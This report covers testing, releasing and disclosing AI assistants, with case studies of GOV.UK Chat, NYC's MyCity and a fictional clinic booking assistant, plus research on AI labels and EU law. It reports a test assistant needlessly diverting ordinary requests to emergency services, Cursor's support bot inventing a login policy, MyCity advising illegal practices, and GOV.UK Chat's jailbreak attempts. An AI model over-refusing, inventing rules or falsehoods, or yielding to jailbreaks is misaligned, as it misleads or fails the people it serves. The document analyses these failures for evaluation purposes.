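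Some newer schemes combine the two. Desai describes a joint offering from the American accountants' body AICPA and AIUC, a company that sets a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. It pairs a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants review a company's controls in areas such as security, with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly tests are an improvement on an annual certificate because an agent can change a lot in a year. The result still depends on what the tests include and who chose the tester.

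### The case for testing in-house

*Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals* (Wang, 2026) presents in-house evaluation as a competitive advantage. There is a good case for it. The supermarket's own staff already know which jobs attract odd applications, while an outside firm may spend its first week learning this. Staff can also test every update on the day it arrives, and they don't have to send candidates' details to another company.

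In-house staff are also more likely to use what they find. A test that runs every night can stop a bad update before it reaches any candidate, while an annual audit may find the same fault ten months later. If the client picks the outside tester, sets the questions and edits the report, it has paid for a test that only looks independent, and it may have learned less than it could have from its own team.

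However, the in-house team has a worse version of this problem, because the supermarket pays its members' whole salary. The supermarket can reduce the pressure by having them report to the board's risk committee instead of the head of recruitment, much as the accord's second and fourth layers propose. That may be enough when the board only wants to know whether the software works.

Testing by the supermarket's own staff isn't enough for the people the software rejects, who can't inspect the tests and have no reason to trust an employer's judgement of its own fairness. The supermarket could let its staff run the regular tests and have the board hire an outside firm once a year to repeat a random sample, add its own tests and publish the results. The outside firm would then have less to do, and the staff would know that the firm might check any of their results.

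## From findings to a release decision and a public statement

A test report lists faults, and the deployer still has to decide whether to release the product. Larkfield Clinic, the fictional clinic with the booking assistant, receives Orrin Testing's report on 2 April 2027. If nobody has decided by then what would stop the launch, the people who want to launch can easily argue that every fault in the report is tolerable.

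### Pass marks before the test

IMDA compares a safety threshold to the pass mark in an exam. It expects each organisation to set its own. Resaro suggests comparing results with earlier versions of the application or with the alternatives to it. Larkfield's alternative is its receptionists, who book the right appointment about 97% of the time. In February, before Orrin starts, the clinic writes down four pass marks:

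1. At least 97% of ordinary booking requests end in the right appointment, in English and in Polish separately.
2. None of 300 messages that describe a possible emergency leads to a routine appointment.
3. Nobody obtains another patient's details by any method.
4. The assistant needlessly refuses or diverts no more than 3% of ordinary requests.

A single leaked record, or a single emergency treated as routine, blocks the release however well the assistant does otherwise.

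### Four findings and four decisions

Larkfield ranks the faults by multiplying severity by exposure, the number of times a year it expects the fault to occur. Its severity scale runs from 1 to 5, but a danger to life is far more than five times as bad as awkward wording, so Larkfield treats each level as ten times as bad as the one below. This gives weights from 1 to 10,000. Larkfield expects 20,000 conversations a year, 2,000 of them in Polish.

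| Finding | Severity | In the test | Expected cases a year | Weighted score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vague message about chest pain gets a routine appointment | 5 | 4 of 300 | 0.8 | 8,000 | Block the release until a retest passes |
| Polish requests for "next Thursday" end up in the wrong week | 3 | 9 of 150 | 120 | 12,000 | Launch in English only |
| Cancelling one child's appointment cancels the whole family's | 3 | 3 of 200 | 15 | 1,500 | Remove the feature and send these requests to a receptionist |
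| The assistant asks for the date of birth twice | 1 | 180 of 600 | 6,000 | 6,000 | Release and fix later |

Across both languages, the assistant booked the right appointment in 585 of 600 ordinary requests, or 97.5%. That would have met a single pass mark of 97%, but the assistant handled only 94% of the Polish requests correctly.

The weighted score ranks the wrong dates above a fault that could kill somebody. If Larkfield had weighted each severity level 20 times as heavily as the one below, the order would be reversed. The score depends so much on the weights that the clinic should use it only to decide which repairs come first, and keep a separate rule for faults that block release.

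### Retesting the repair and what it broke

In April the builder adds a filter that looks for symptoms of an emergency. Orrin tests the assistant with 300 new messages, since the builder may have adjusted the filter to suit the old ones. The assistant gives the emergency number every time. But it now also diverts 18 of 200 ordinary requests (9%), up from 2 before the filter was added. For example, it tells a patient who wants a routine review of her heart tablets to call an ambulance. The launch has to wait because 9% is three times the limit.

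The builder changes the filter so that the assistant first asks whether the patient has symptoms now. In a second retest, again with new messages, the assistant handles all 300 possible emergencies correctly and diverts 4 of 200 ordinary requests. The difference between 2 and 4 could easily be chance, and 4 is within the limit. Larkfield can now release the assistant, although 300 messages without a failure still can't rule out a failure rate just below 1%.

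The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) applies a similar rule to GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from official guidance. According to *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the GDS team scores the chatbot on six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and how often it answers. Each change should improve at least one criterion without making any of the others worse.

### When a result stops applying

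A test result describes one version of the application, used by certain people. Larkfield should retest before it makes any of these changes:

| Change | Example at the clinic | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider retires the fixed release | Everything, after calibrating any LLM judge again |
| Instructions | A new line in the system prompt asks for shorter replies | Emergencies, needless refusals and a sample of the rest |
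| Data source | A second surgery's doctors join the diary | Bookings, especially with doctors who share a surname |
| Tool | The assistant can order repeat prescriptions | The new task, with fresh red teaming |
| User group | The clinic opens the assistant to Polish speakers | All four pass marks, in Polish |

The clinic should also retest after a serious incident, a rise in complaints, or news of an attack that works on similar assistants, even if the product hasn't changed. Patients' questions can change too, for instance when a new vaccine comes out. Resaro recommends picking the live questions that differ most from the original test questions, writing correct answers to them, and checking the application's replies against those answers.

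### Release in stages, with a way back

Larkfield first offers the assistant to a quarter of its English-speaking patients. That should produce about 350 conversations in four weeks, few enough for the receptionists to read them all. A fault that affects 1% of conversations would have a 97% chance of appearing at least once.

When something goes wrong, a receptionist writes an incident report. It records what the patient typed, what the assistant did, which version was running, who has contacted the patient and why the tests missed the fault. Orrin adds the case to its test questions so that it will notice if a later update brings the fault back.

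Larkfield also decides in advance what would make it withdraw the assistant, such as one leaked record, and who can do so at a weekend. GDS's *Turning GOV.UK Chat off* gives instructions for withdrawing its own assistant. A member of staff with the right permissions changes a setting and records the reason. The web version and the connection that the government's app uses have separate switches. A clinic also needs enough receptionists to take the extra calls when the assistant is off, or its managers will hesitate to use the switch.

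### GOV.UK Chat

GDS built its first prototype in July 2023. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) describes five phases of testing. The first three were internal and included a red-teaming exercise. A dozen users took part in the fourth, and GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth. Nearly 70% of survey respondents found the answers useful. But GDS concluded that the answers weren't accurate enough for GOV.UK, and that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

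GDS therefore ran another limited trial instead of launching the chatbot publicly. In November 2024 it put links to the chatbot on selected business pages and used a waiting list to control the number of users (GDS, *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). Experts from the tax authority, HMRC, helped score the answers. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), published the same day, GDS acknowledged that internal testing had already produced cases of *jailbreaking*, or manipulating a model into giving inappropriate or harmful replies, and that more were possible.

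In that trial, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Another 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a four-week trial in the GOV.UK app in 2025. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, and that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the accuracy figure covers only the questions it answered, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions got an accurate answer, 9 got a flawed one and 12 got none. GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published guidance, so the flawed answers were often incomplete.

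GDS also counted 508 jailbreak attempts in the two trials and reports that its safeguards stopped them all, though the count can include only the attempts GDS recognised. The government's transparency record for the chatbot, GDS's *DSIT*, adds that AISI and a separate security check both found the system resilient, but warned that nobody could guarantee every attack would fail.

On 26 March 2026, GDS opened the chatbot to everyone with the app, without publicity. Over the following weeks, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, and its performance matched that in the latest trial. GDS announced the launch on 14 May in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The app had 563,000 registered users by then, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the chatbot experimental.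 GDS had also planned to start testing ways of offering it on the GOV.UK website later in 2026.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, tried the chatbot in May. The chatbot answered a question about bank interest well, but it said that giving a house to a sister would not lead to capital gains tax, when it can. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) found that accuracy on tax appeared to be below 90%, though from a much smaller sample. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, so a score for each major topic would be more useful than GDS's single figure for all of them. GDS also didn't publish a pass mark with its results, so outsiders can't tell whether 90% was the target or the score the chatbot reached.

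### MyCity

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners find and follow the city's rules. In March 2024 The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, reported that it was telling businesses to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. It also failed to give the correct minimum wage. These were basic questions with known answers, so a morning's test with a few dozen like them would probably have revealed the problem.

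Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised repairs, as The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reported. One of his advisers compared the chatbot to MapQuest, an online map service that made mistakes at first and then improved. The city added a more prominent warning not to treat the replies as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the chatbot replied "Yes". Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

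The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict which questions the chatbot would answer. But in March 2025 it extended the chatbot from business questions to city services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025), published that December, found that the chatbot was still in beta and not consistently accurate.

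Adams' successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the city's chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That was 22 months after the first reports of illegal advice.

Nobody has given the two chatbots the same test, so their accuracy can't be compared. Both made serious mistakes while people were using them, and GOV.UK Chat benefited from newer models. The two governments differed most clearly in how they responded to early errors. GDS kept access limited until its scores improved, while New York left its chatbot open to everyone and relied on warnings. The MapQuest comparison is a fair argument for learning from real use, but a city can do that by inviting a few hundred businesses to use the chatbot and having an expert check its answers.

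### What to publish about a test

A useful public statement lets readers work out what the tester examined and what is still wrong. Larkfield's could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tester | Orrin Testing, which had no part in building or running the assistant |
| Who paid | Larkfield Clinic, which also chose the tester |
| Version and dates | Build 1.4, 1–19 March 2027. Retests of build 1.5 on 26–30 April and build 1.6, the released version, on 10–12 May. |
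| Scope | Bookings, emergencies, medical advice and disclosure of patients' details, in English and Polish. Orrin did not test the diary supplier's own systems. |
| Method | Invented patients, set questions and red teaming, with access to the system instructions and internal logs |
| Results | In March, 444 of 450 English booking requests and 141 of 150 Polish ones succeeded, but 4 of 300 possible emergencies got routine appointments. In May, none of 300 did, and the assistant needlessly diverted 4 of 200 ordinary requests. |
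| Unfixed faults | It may book the wrong week in Polish and can't safely cancel one child's appointment without affecting the family's others. Please phone for either. It may ask for your date of birth twice. |

Larkfield should update the statement whenever it releases a new version. If it has retested only part of that version, the statement should specify which part.

### How "independently tested" can mislead

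On 3 April, the day after receiving the report, Larkfield could truthfully have advertised its assistant as "independently tested", even though the assistant would still have offered some patients with chest pain a routine appointment. "Independently tested" doesn't mean that the product passed, or even that the tester examined the version on sale. A company might also use the phrase when an outside firm had tested only the underlying model or checked only for swearing.

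The word "independent" also needs explaining. AISI tested GOV.UK Chat from outside the team that built it, but AISI and GDS belong to the same government department. GDS has said this publicly, so readers can judge how much it matters.

Claims about test results can also break the law. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, announced a case against Workado, a company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose text, little better than a coin toss. Workado had also claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, the model behind it had been trained to work well only on academic writing.

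Workado settled, and the final order, approved in August 2025, bars it from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. An airline could make a similar mistake even after an honest test if it advertised its chatbot's score on synthetic questions as the share of customers who will get a correct answer.

The press release for GOV.UK Chat, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026), promised "clear, reliable answers instantly". It didn't mention the 90% accuracy score, although GDS had published it two months earlier, along with an average wait of 10.7 seconds. A link to those results would have given readers a more realistic idea of what to expect.

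### What to keep back

A deployer can reasonably withhold the exact messages used in a successful attack until the builder has fixed the fault, but many faults don't need to be kept secret. Larkfield can describe the problem with Polish dates in full, because patients who know about it can protect themselves by phoning, and an attacker gains almost nothing from the description. If Orrin had found a message that made the assistant reveal medical records, the clinic should have published only the type of fault, its severity and whether the builder had fixed it.

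GDS made a similar distinction when it released GOV.UK Chat's source code, publishing the program's logic but keeping the prompts private (*Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat*, 2025). Its jailbreak tests had shown that access to the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. The decision makes the software harder to maintain and prevents outsiders from checking the prompts for mistakes.

A deployer can invite outsiders to look for ways around its AI safeguards without publishing every successful attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have broadly welcomed such schemes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

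If an attack exposes patients' records and the builder can't stop it, Larkfield should disconnect the assistant from the records as well as withhold the message. Another attacker may find the same message without reading the report.

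## Why tell users that content is AI-generated, and how they respond

A statement about testing is useful only to people who know they are dealing with a machine. In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software, didn't know this when they emailed customer support. Cursor had started logging them out whenever they switched devices. Fortune reported that the machine, under the name "Sam", replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, one email described the limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

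Cursor had no such policy. Sam was a chatbot and had invented it. Customers complained on Reddit and Hacker News, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039*. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, corrected the claim on Reddit. He later apologised, said the company had refunded the customer, and blamed the logouts on a change meant to make sessions more secure. Cursor kept using AI for its first replies to support emails but began labelling those replies as AI-generated.

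A label can't stop a chatbot from inventing a policy, though it might make customers quicker to doubt one. But many customers believed that Sam, Cursor's chatbot, was a person, and Cursor could have prevented that with a label at almost no expense.

### The case for disclosure and the objections to it

Suppose a bank uses AI to answer emails about mortgages. A customer asks whether she can repay £20,000 early without a charge, and gets a reply signed "Sam".

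A customer who asks her bank about a charge and gets an unlabelled AI-generated answer will probably assume that an employee has read her question. The bank has then misled her, even if the answer is right. This is the simplest argument for disclosure, and it doesn't depend on how customers react. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, similarly argue that patients have a right to know where information about their care comes from, and that hiding it would worsen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. The main objection is that labels make people distrust correct content. If the customer takes "AI-generated" to mean "probably wrong", an accurate label could leave her worse informed about the charge, and she may ignore good advice and go on paying interest she could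 have avoided.

Disclosure also lets her decide how carefully to check the answer. If she knows that language models sometimes invent rules, she might look at her mortgage contract before moving the money. But people tend to stop noticing a warning that appears on every message. Even when they notice it, they may not care, like the early users of GOV.UK Chat who trusted the GOV.UK name.

A bank customer may also want to talk to a person, for example because she has just lost her job. A label can show her that she hasn't reached one yet, and how to do so. This works only if the bank labels its AI replies consistently. Once customers are used to the labels, they may assume any unlabelled reply is from a human and trust it more. A missing label could then mislead them more than if the bank had never used labels.

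Disclosure can make clear who is responsible if it names the organisation as well as the machine, as in "Our AI assistant wrote this reply, and the bank stands by it." "AI can make mistakes" is closer to an excuse, and Air Canada went further by denying liability for its chatbot's answer. Sceptics may fairly reply that a label adds little if an employee has really checked the text, because she has taken responsibility for it. But if she only glanced at it, her approval adds little beyond her name.

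Most of these objections are predictions about how people behave, which experiments can test.

### What disclosure does to trust

The best-known evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust comes from Schilke and Reimann, two professors at the University of Arizona. Their article *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In each experiment, people trusted someone less after learning that they had used AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

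People who often used AI themselves reacted in much the same way. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labelling images in social media, summarises the experiments and reports that trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

Schilke and Reimann have since studied why disclosing AI use can reduce trust. In one of the experiments in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. They rated their trust in him at 2.38 on average, compared with 2.81 in the other group, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The results were consistent with readers finding the director's way of working unusual, which made him seem less committed to his job and less authentic, and so reduced their trust in him.

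Ninety-four people is a small sample, although a repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. A dismissal letter is also one of the least sympathetic uses of AI. More importantly for a deployer, these experiments measure trust in a person or firm that readers expected to do the work. A professor who lets software grade essays may seem to be neglecting his duties, but a bank is much less open to that criticism if it has always presented its chatbot as software. The results therefore apply more directly to a letter signed by the branch manager than to a chatbot's replies.

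Labels can also lower trust in the writer without lowering trust in the text. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers thought writers were less qualified and less hard-working if they were labeled as having used AI, but trusted the quality of the writing just as much.

### Patients who preferred the AI's replies

The Duke University study by Cavalier and colleagues is more useful to a deployer because it measures the effect of the label separately from the effect of the text. In late 2023, 1,455 members of the health system's patient advisory committee rated replies to three invented patient messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. GPT-3.5 wrote some of the replies and doctors wrote the rest. The researchers randomly assigned each reply a statement that AI had written it, a statement that the doctor had, or no statement, so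 some of the statements were false.

On a five-point scale, patients were 0.30 points more satisfied with the AI's replies than with the doctors', and felt better cared for by 0.43 points. The AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. But regardless of who wrote the reply, patients were 0.13 points less satisfied when the statement named AI than when it named the doctor, and 0.09 points less satisfied than when there was no statement. Overall, 78% were satisfied when the statement named AI, 82% when it named the doctor and 81% when there was no statement.

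The label's effect didn't detectably depend on who had written the reply or how serious the subject was. On these figures, a hospital that replaced doctors' unlabelled replies with labelled AI ones would therefore have gained about 0.2 points. It would have gained slightly more by leaving the AI replies unlabelled, but Cavalier and colleagues think that is a poor reason not to label them.

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact numbers. The patients read about somebody else's invented illness. They were volunteers from one health system, and those who answered were older and better educated than those who didn't. Doctors had already checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the study can't show whether a label would have helped patients notice a dangerous mistake.

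### Customers who hung up

*Machines vs. Humans*, published in 2019 by Xueming Luo and three colleagues, reports the largest penalty for disclosure, from a field experiment with real money at stake. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. When the chatbot didn't reveal what it was, it sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing that it was a chatbot at the start of the call reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

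Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it performed just as well. Luo and colleagues treat this as a prejudice against machines, which it may well be, and suggest disclosing later to reduce the damage. The result also shows that customers cared a great deal about whether they were talking to a machine, which is a strong reason to tell them while they can still act on it. If a bank can make a sale only by hiding that the caller is a chatbot, it is hard to count losing that sale as a harm caused by disclosure.

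*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports a later field experiment that found a much smaller effect. A truck-sharing platform's voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers, and disclosure at the start of the call reduced the probability of a response by about 11%. The two experiments measured different things, so the smaller effect doesn't show that people have got used to chatbots since 2019. The drivers were already dealing with the platform, and a call about a load is more welcome than a sales pitch.

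The researchers also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words like "um". These raised the response probability by 5.6% and drivers' stated willingness to take an order by 10.1%, and results still improved when the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot. Deployers should be careful with this remedy, because someone who missed the opening disclosure will find a hesitating voice even more convincingly human. The chatbot should at least identify itself again whenever a caller seems unsure.

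In advertising, the penalty for disclosing AI use depends on what customers think they are paying for. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes research in which disclosing AI use in adverts reduced click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advert emphasised efficient machines. By the same logic, a bank may lose very little by labelling an answer about opening hours as AI-generated, but more by labelling a letter of condolence.

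### Labels that people believe but do not act on

Labels also need to work on readers who like what they are reading. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each person read a message written by GPT-4o that argued for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

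The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 0.11 points more among readers who saw the AI label than among those who saw no label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.73 to 1.96, so if the label weakened the messages, it probably reduced their effect by less than a fifth. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

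Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed it, but they didn't treat it as a reason to discount the argument. This may be partly because the label described the model as an "expert" and few people had firm views on the policies. The researchers had also corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers who ignored the label weren't being careless about the facts. Older readers were a partial exception, as they found a message less persuasive when they thought it came from AI instead of a human expert.

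Two experiments extend this to conversations. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice that the source was AI had almost no effect on how far the chatbot changed people's minds, but a notice that also disclosed the chatbot's intention to persuade them reduced that change by 6.83 points. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested different banners above a chatbot that flattered its users, including "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banners changed what the 2,610 participants thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

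A label therefore does little to protect the bank's customers from a sales pitch. If the bank's mortgage assistant is also meant to sell life insurance, telling customers so is at least as important as telling them it is a machine.

### Whether labels help people catch mistakes

A label that lowers trust is useful only if it makes people doubt wrong answers more. Ideally, they would stay confident in right ones.

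In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested how people respond to these labels on news headlines, in two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them false, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. Labelling a headline as AI-generated reduced its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it by 2.66 percentage points on average. Labelling false headlines as false reduced them by 9.33 points.

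Labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered their accuracy ratings by about 0.2 points on a six-point scale, whether the headlines were true or false. Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and the labels hardly changed that gap. Readers became slightly more suspicious but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Ratings also fell for human-written headlines that the researchers deliberately mislabelled as AI-generated.

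In these experiments, from 2023 and 2024, participants gave quick ratings of headlines without a source, and most finished in about six minutes. A bank customer with £20,000 at stake has more reason to look something up, and whether she does matters much more than how she would rate the answer on a scale.

Suppose the bank's chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and that a customer who checks an answer always finds out whether it is right. Customers could react to a label in quite different ways:

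| What customers do | Right answers checked | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label: they check one answer in ten | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Label: they check one in five, at random | 190 | 0 | 10 |
| Label: they check nothing and reject one in five | 0 | 190 | 10 |
| Label and a link to the contract: they check half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones | 95 | 0 | 25 |

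A label that makes people check twice as often at random can be worthwhile, even though it doesn't help them tell good answers from bad. People make 100 more checks and avoid five more mistakes, which is worth it if a check takes a minute and a mistake costs hundreds of pounds. A label that makes people reject answers without checking prevents the same number of mistakes, but they also reject 190 correct answers. Both reactions could produce the same fall in a survey rating.

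Altay and Gilardi, Gallegos and colleagues, and Cavalier and colleagues all measured people's opinions, not whether anyone looked anything up. It is therefore plausible that disclosure helps people decide how much to check, but there is still too little evidence to show it. A broader 2026 evidence review from the Social Science Research Council, on ways to counter misinformation, found that content labels reduce credibility modestly on average and that their effects vary widely. It advised against relying on labels alone.

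A deployer can fill part of this gap itself. The bank could give 200 volunteers ten answers each, two of them wrong, and show the label to half of the volunteers. It would then count how many people in each group opened the contract, with separate counts for right and wrong answers. If the label makes no difference, the bank should focus on reducing mistakes and improving links. It should keep the label anyway, because customers have a right to know that an AI wrote the reply.

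### What people make of text without a label

Research on fact-checking gives some reason to worry about missing labels. When a platform marks only some false stories as false, people become more likely to believe the unmarked false ones, which researchers call the *implied truth effect*. Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect with AI labels and didn't find it. In their second experiment, labelling some headlines changed the ratings of unlabelled ones by 0.04 points out of six, which could easily be due to chance. But participants saw only a handful of headlines over a few minutes, which is hardly enough to form a habit. Someone who has seen labels on a bank's AI replies for two years may interpret a missing label differently.

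It is also unclear what people assume when they see no label. At Duke, patients rated unlabelled replies about the same as those attributed to the doctor, which Cavalier and colleagues take as a possible sign that the patients assumed a human had written them. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Patients probably have more reason than survey participants to expect a reply from a person they know.

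This uncertainty can hurt human writers too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, describes earlier research showing that people penalise AI-written content where they believe it is mixed with human work. Without reliable labels, readers may suspect any book, including one written by a person. The bank's staff could have the same problem if customers start to suspect that every polite email is automated. Consistent labelling would protect staff a little, provided that customers trust that unlabelled emails were written by a person.

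### Text that an employee has checked

The evidence conflicts on whether human review makes a label unnecessary. According to Ober, Schilke and Reimann tested gentler disclosures, such as saying that a person had reviewed the AI's output, and trust still fell in every case. Altay and Gilardi found that the label had no significant effect on how readers responded to headlines when they learned that AI had only polished a journalist's article or written a first draft from the journalist's sources.

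The findings may differ partly because the researchers asked about different things. A reader can think less of a journalist for using AI and still believe the headline. This is somewhat reassuring for a deployer that worries mainly about whether people will believe correct information. But if a message is meant to show that a particular person cares, such as a doctor's letter to a frightened patient, mentioning that the doctor reviewed it may not be enough.

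### The incentive to stay silent

If disclosing AI use lowers trust, people have a reason to hide it. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls most when others discover AI use that a person did not disclose.

Someone who cared only about trust could compare the two losses. If telling costs *D*, being found out costs *E*, and the chance of being found out is *p*, then staying silent pays on average when

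p × E < D

or when p is less than D ÷ E. Suppose telling costs 16 points of trust and being found out costs 30, the second figure being invented. Silence then pays if the chance of discovery is below 53%. A job applicant who used AI for one cover letter may well like those odds.

A company's odds are much worse because it takes the same risk with every customer. If the bank sends 5,000 AI-written emails under human names, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing that AI wrote it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%. One customer who posts the email online can then make the other 4,999 wonder about theirs. This is roughly what happened to Cursor, but we can't tell from its case how much being found out hurt the company, because the customers who cancelled may have been angrier about the false login policy, or the logouts themselves, than about Sam.

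The calculation also leaves out the customers' interests. Even if the bank could be sure nobody would find out, its customers would still be making mortgage decisions with a false idea of who was advising them.

Companies that disclose their use of AI can still lose out in the short run. If one bank labels its AI-generated replies and its competitor doesn't, only the first bank loses trust. In their later paper, Schilke and Reimann warn that compulsory disclosure has the same problem if nobody enforces it, because the people who comply lose trust and the rest don't. They also expect this loss of trust to shrink as AI use comes to seem normal, though nobody yet knows how quickly that will happen. Some jurisdictions already require disclosure in certain cases, which at least gives competitors the same duty.

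Employees inside the bank face the same conflict. A clerk who admits that AI drafted her emails may look lazier than a colleague who also uses AI but says nothing. Schilke and Reimann suggest that employers could enforce disclosure with tools such as AI detectors. This risks wrongly accusing clerks who wrote their own emails, because a detector can be far less accurate than its maker advertises, as the US case against Workado alleged.

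For emails written with its own software, the bank can do better by having the system record that it drafted a reply and add the label automatically. Clerks then don't have to risk their reputations by disclosing that they used AI, and customers don't have to guess which clerks are being honest about it.

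## What the law requires users to be told

EU law doesn't require a bank to label every email its AI drafts. The bank doesn't have to mention AI to the customer if an employee properly checks the email and sends it herself, but the customer has a right to know if the software sends it on its own.

These rules come from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. They also cover organisations outside the EU if they direct their AI's output to people inside it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each duty with dozens of examples. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

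### When a deployer is also a "provider"

The Act defines the "provider" of an AI system as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and offers it or puts it into service under their own name. If an airline runs a chatbot under its own name, built on an OpenAI model, the airline is the provider whether its staff or a contractor built the chatbot. The airline is also the deployer, so it can owe both sets of duties. OpenAI has no direct duty under Article 50 for that chatbot, because the article applies to finished systems and OpenAI supplied only the model.

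If the airline buys a finished chatbot and uses it unmodified, the seller is the provider. But if the airline trains the chatbot further and launches the result under its own name, it becomes the provider of the new version. The guidelines give no example of a company that changes only the logo. An airline that does this should agree in the contract who supplies the notice to customers, and check that the notice appears.

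### Telling people they are dealing with AI

The provider, as the Act defines the term, must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction starts. This rule covers chatbots, voice assistants, and software that writes and sends emails on its own, so a support bot like Cursor's "Sam" would now need a label in the EU. An AI agent that contacts people must also disclose whom it is acting for.

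A line such as "You are interacting with an AI system" at the top of the chat window is enough in most cases. It is not enough to include a clause in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant" or announce that "Services on this website use AI". The European Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in financial advice, health advice and complaints handling. The system must also identify itself as AI when a user asks what it is or seems confused about it.

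No notice is necessary if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding tool available only to professional developers, but not a public helpdesk chatbot, whose users may include children and people who know little about AI. Although most people know that chatbots exist, they may not recognise when they are using one.

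Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, are also exempt. However, a police chatbot that takes crime reports from the public still has to identify itself.

### Marks that software can read

The provider must also put a machine-readable mark on the text, images, audio and video that its system generates, and provide a way to detect the mark. This duty doesn't apply to standard editing, such as correcting grammar, or to changes that leave the meaning essentially the same. The Commission counts translation as such a change, but a summary needs a mark.

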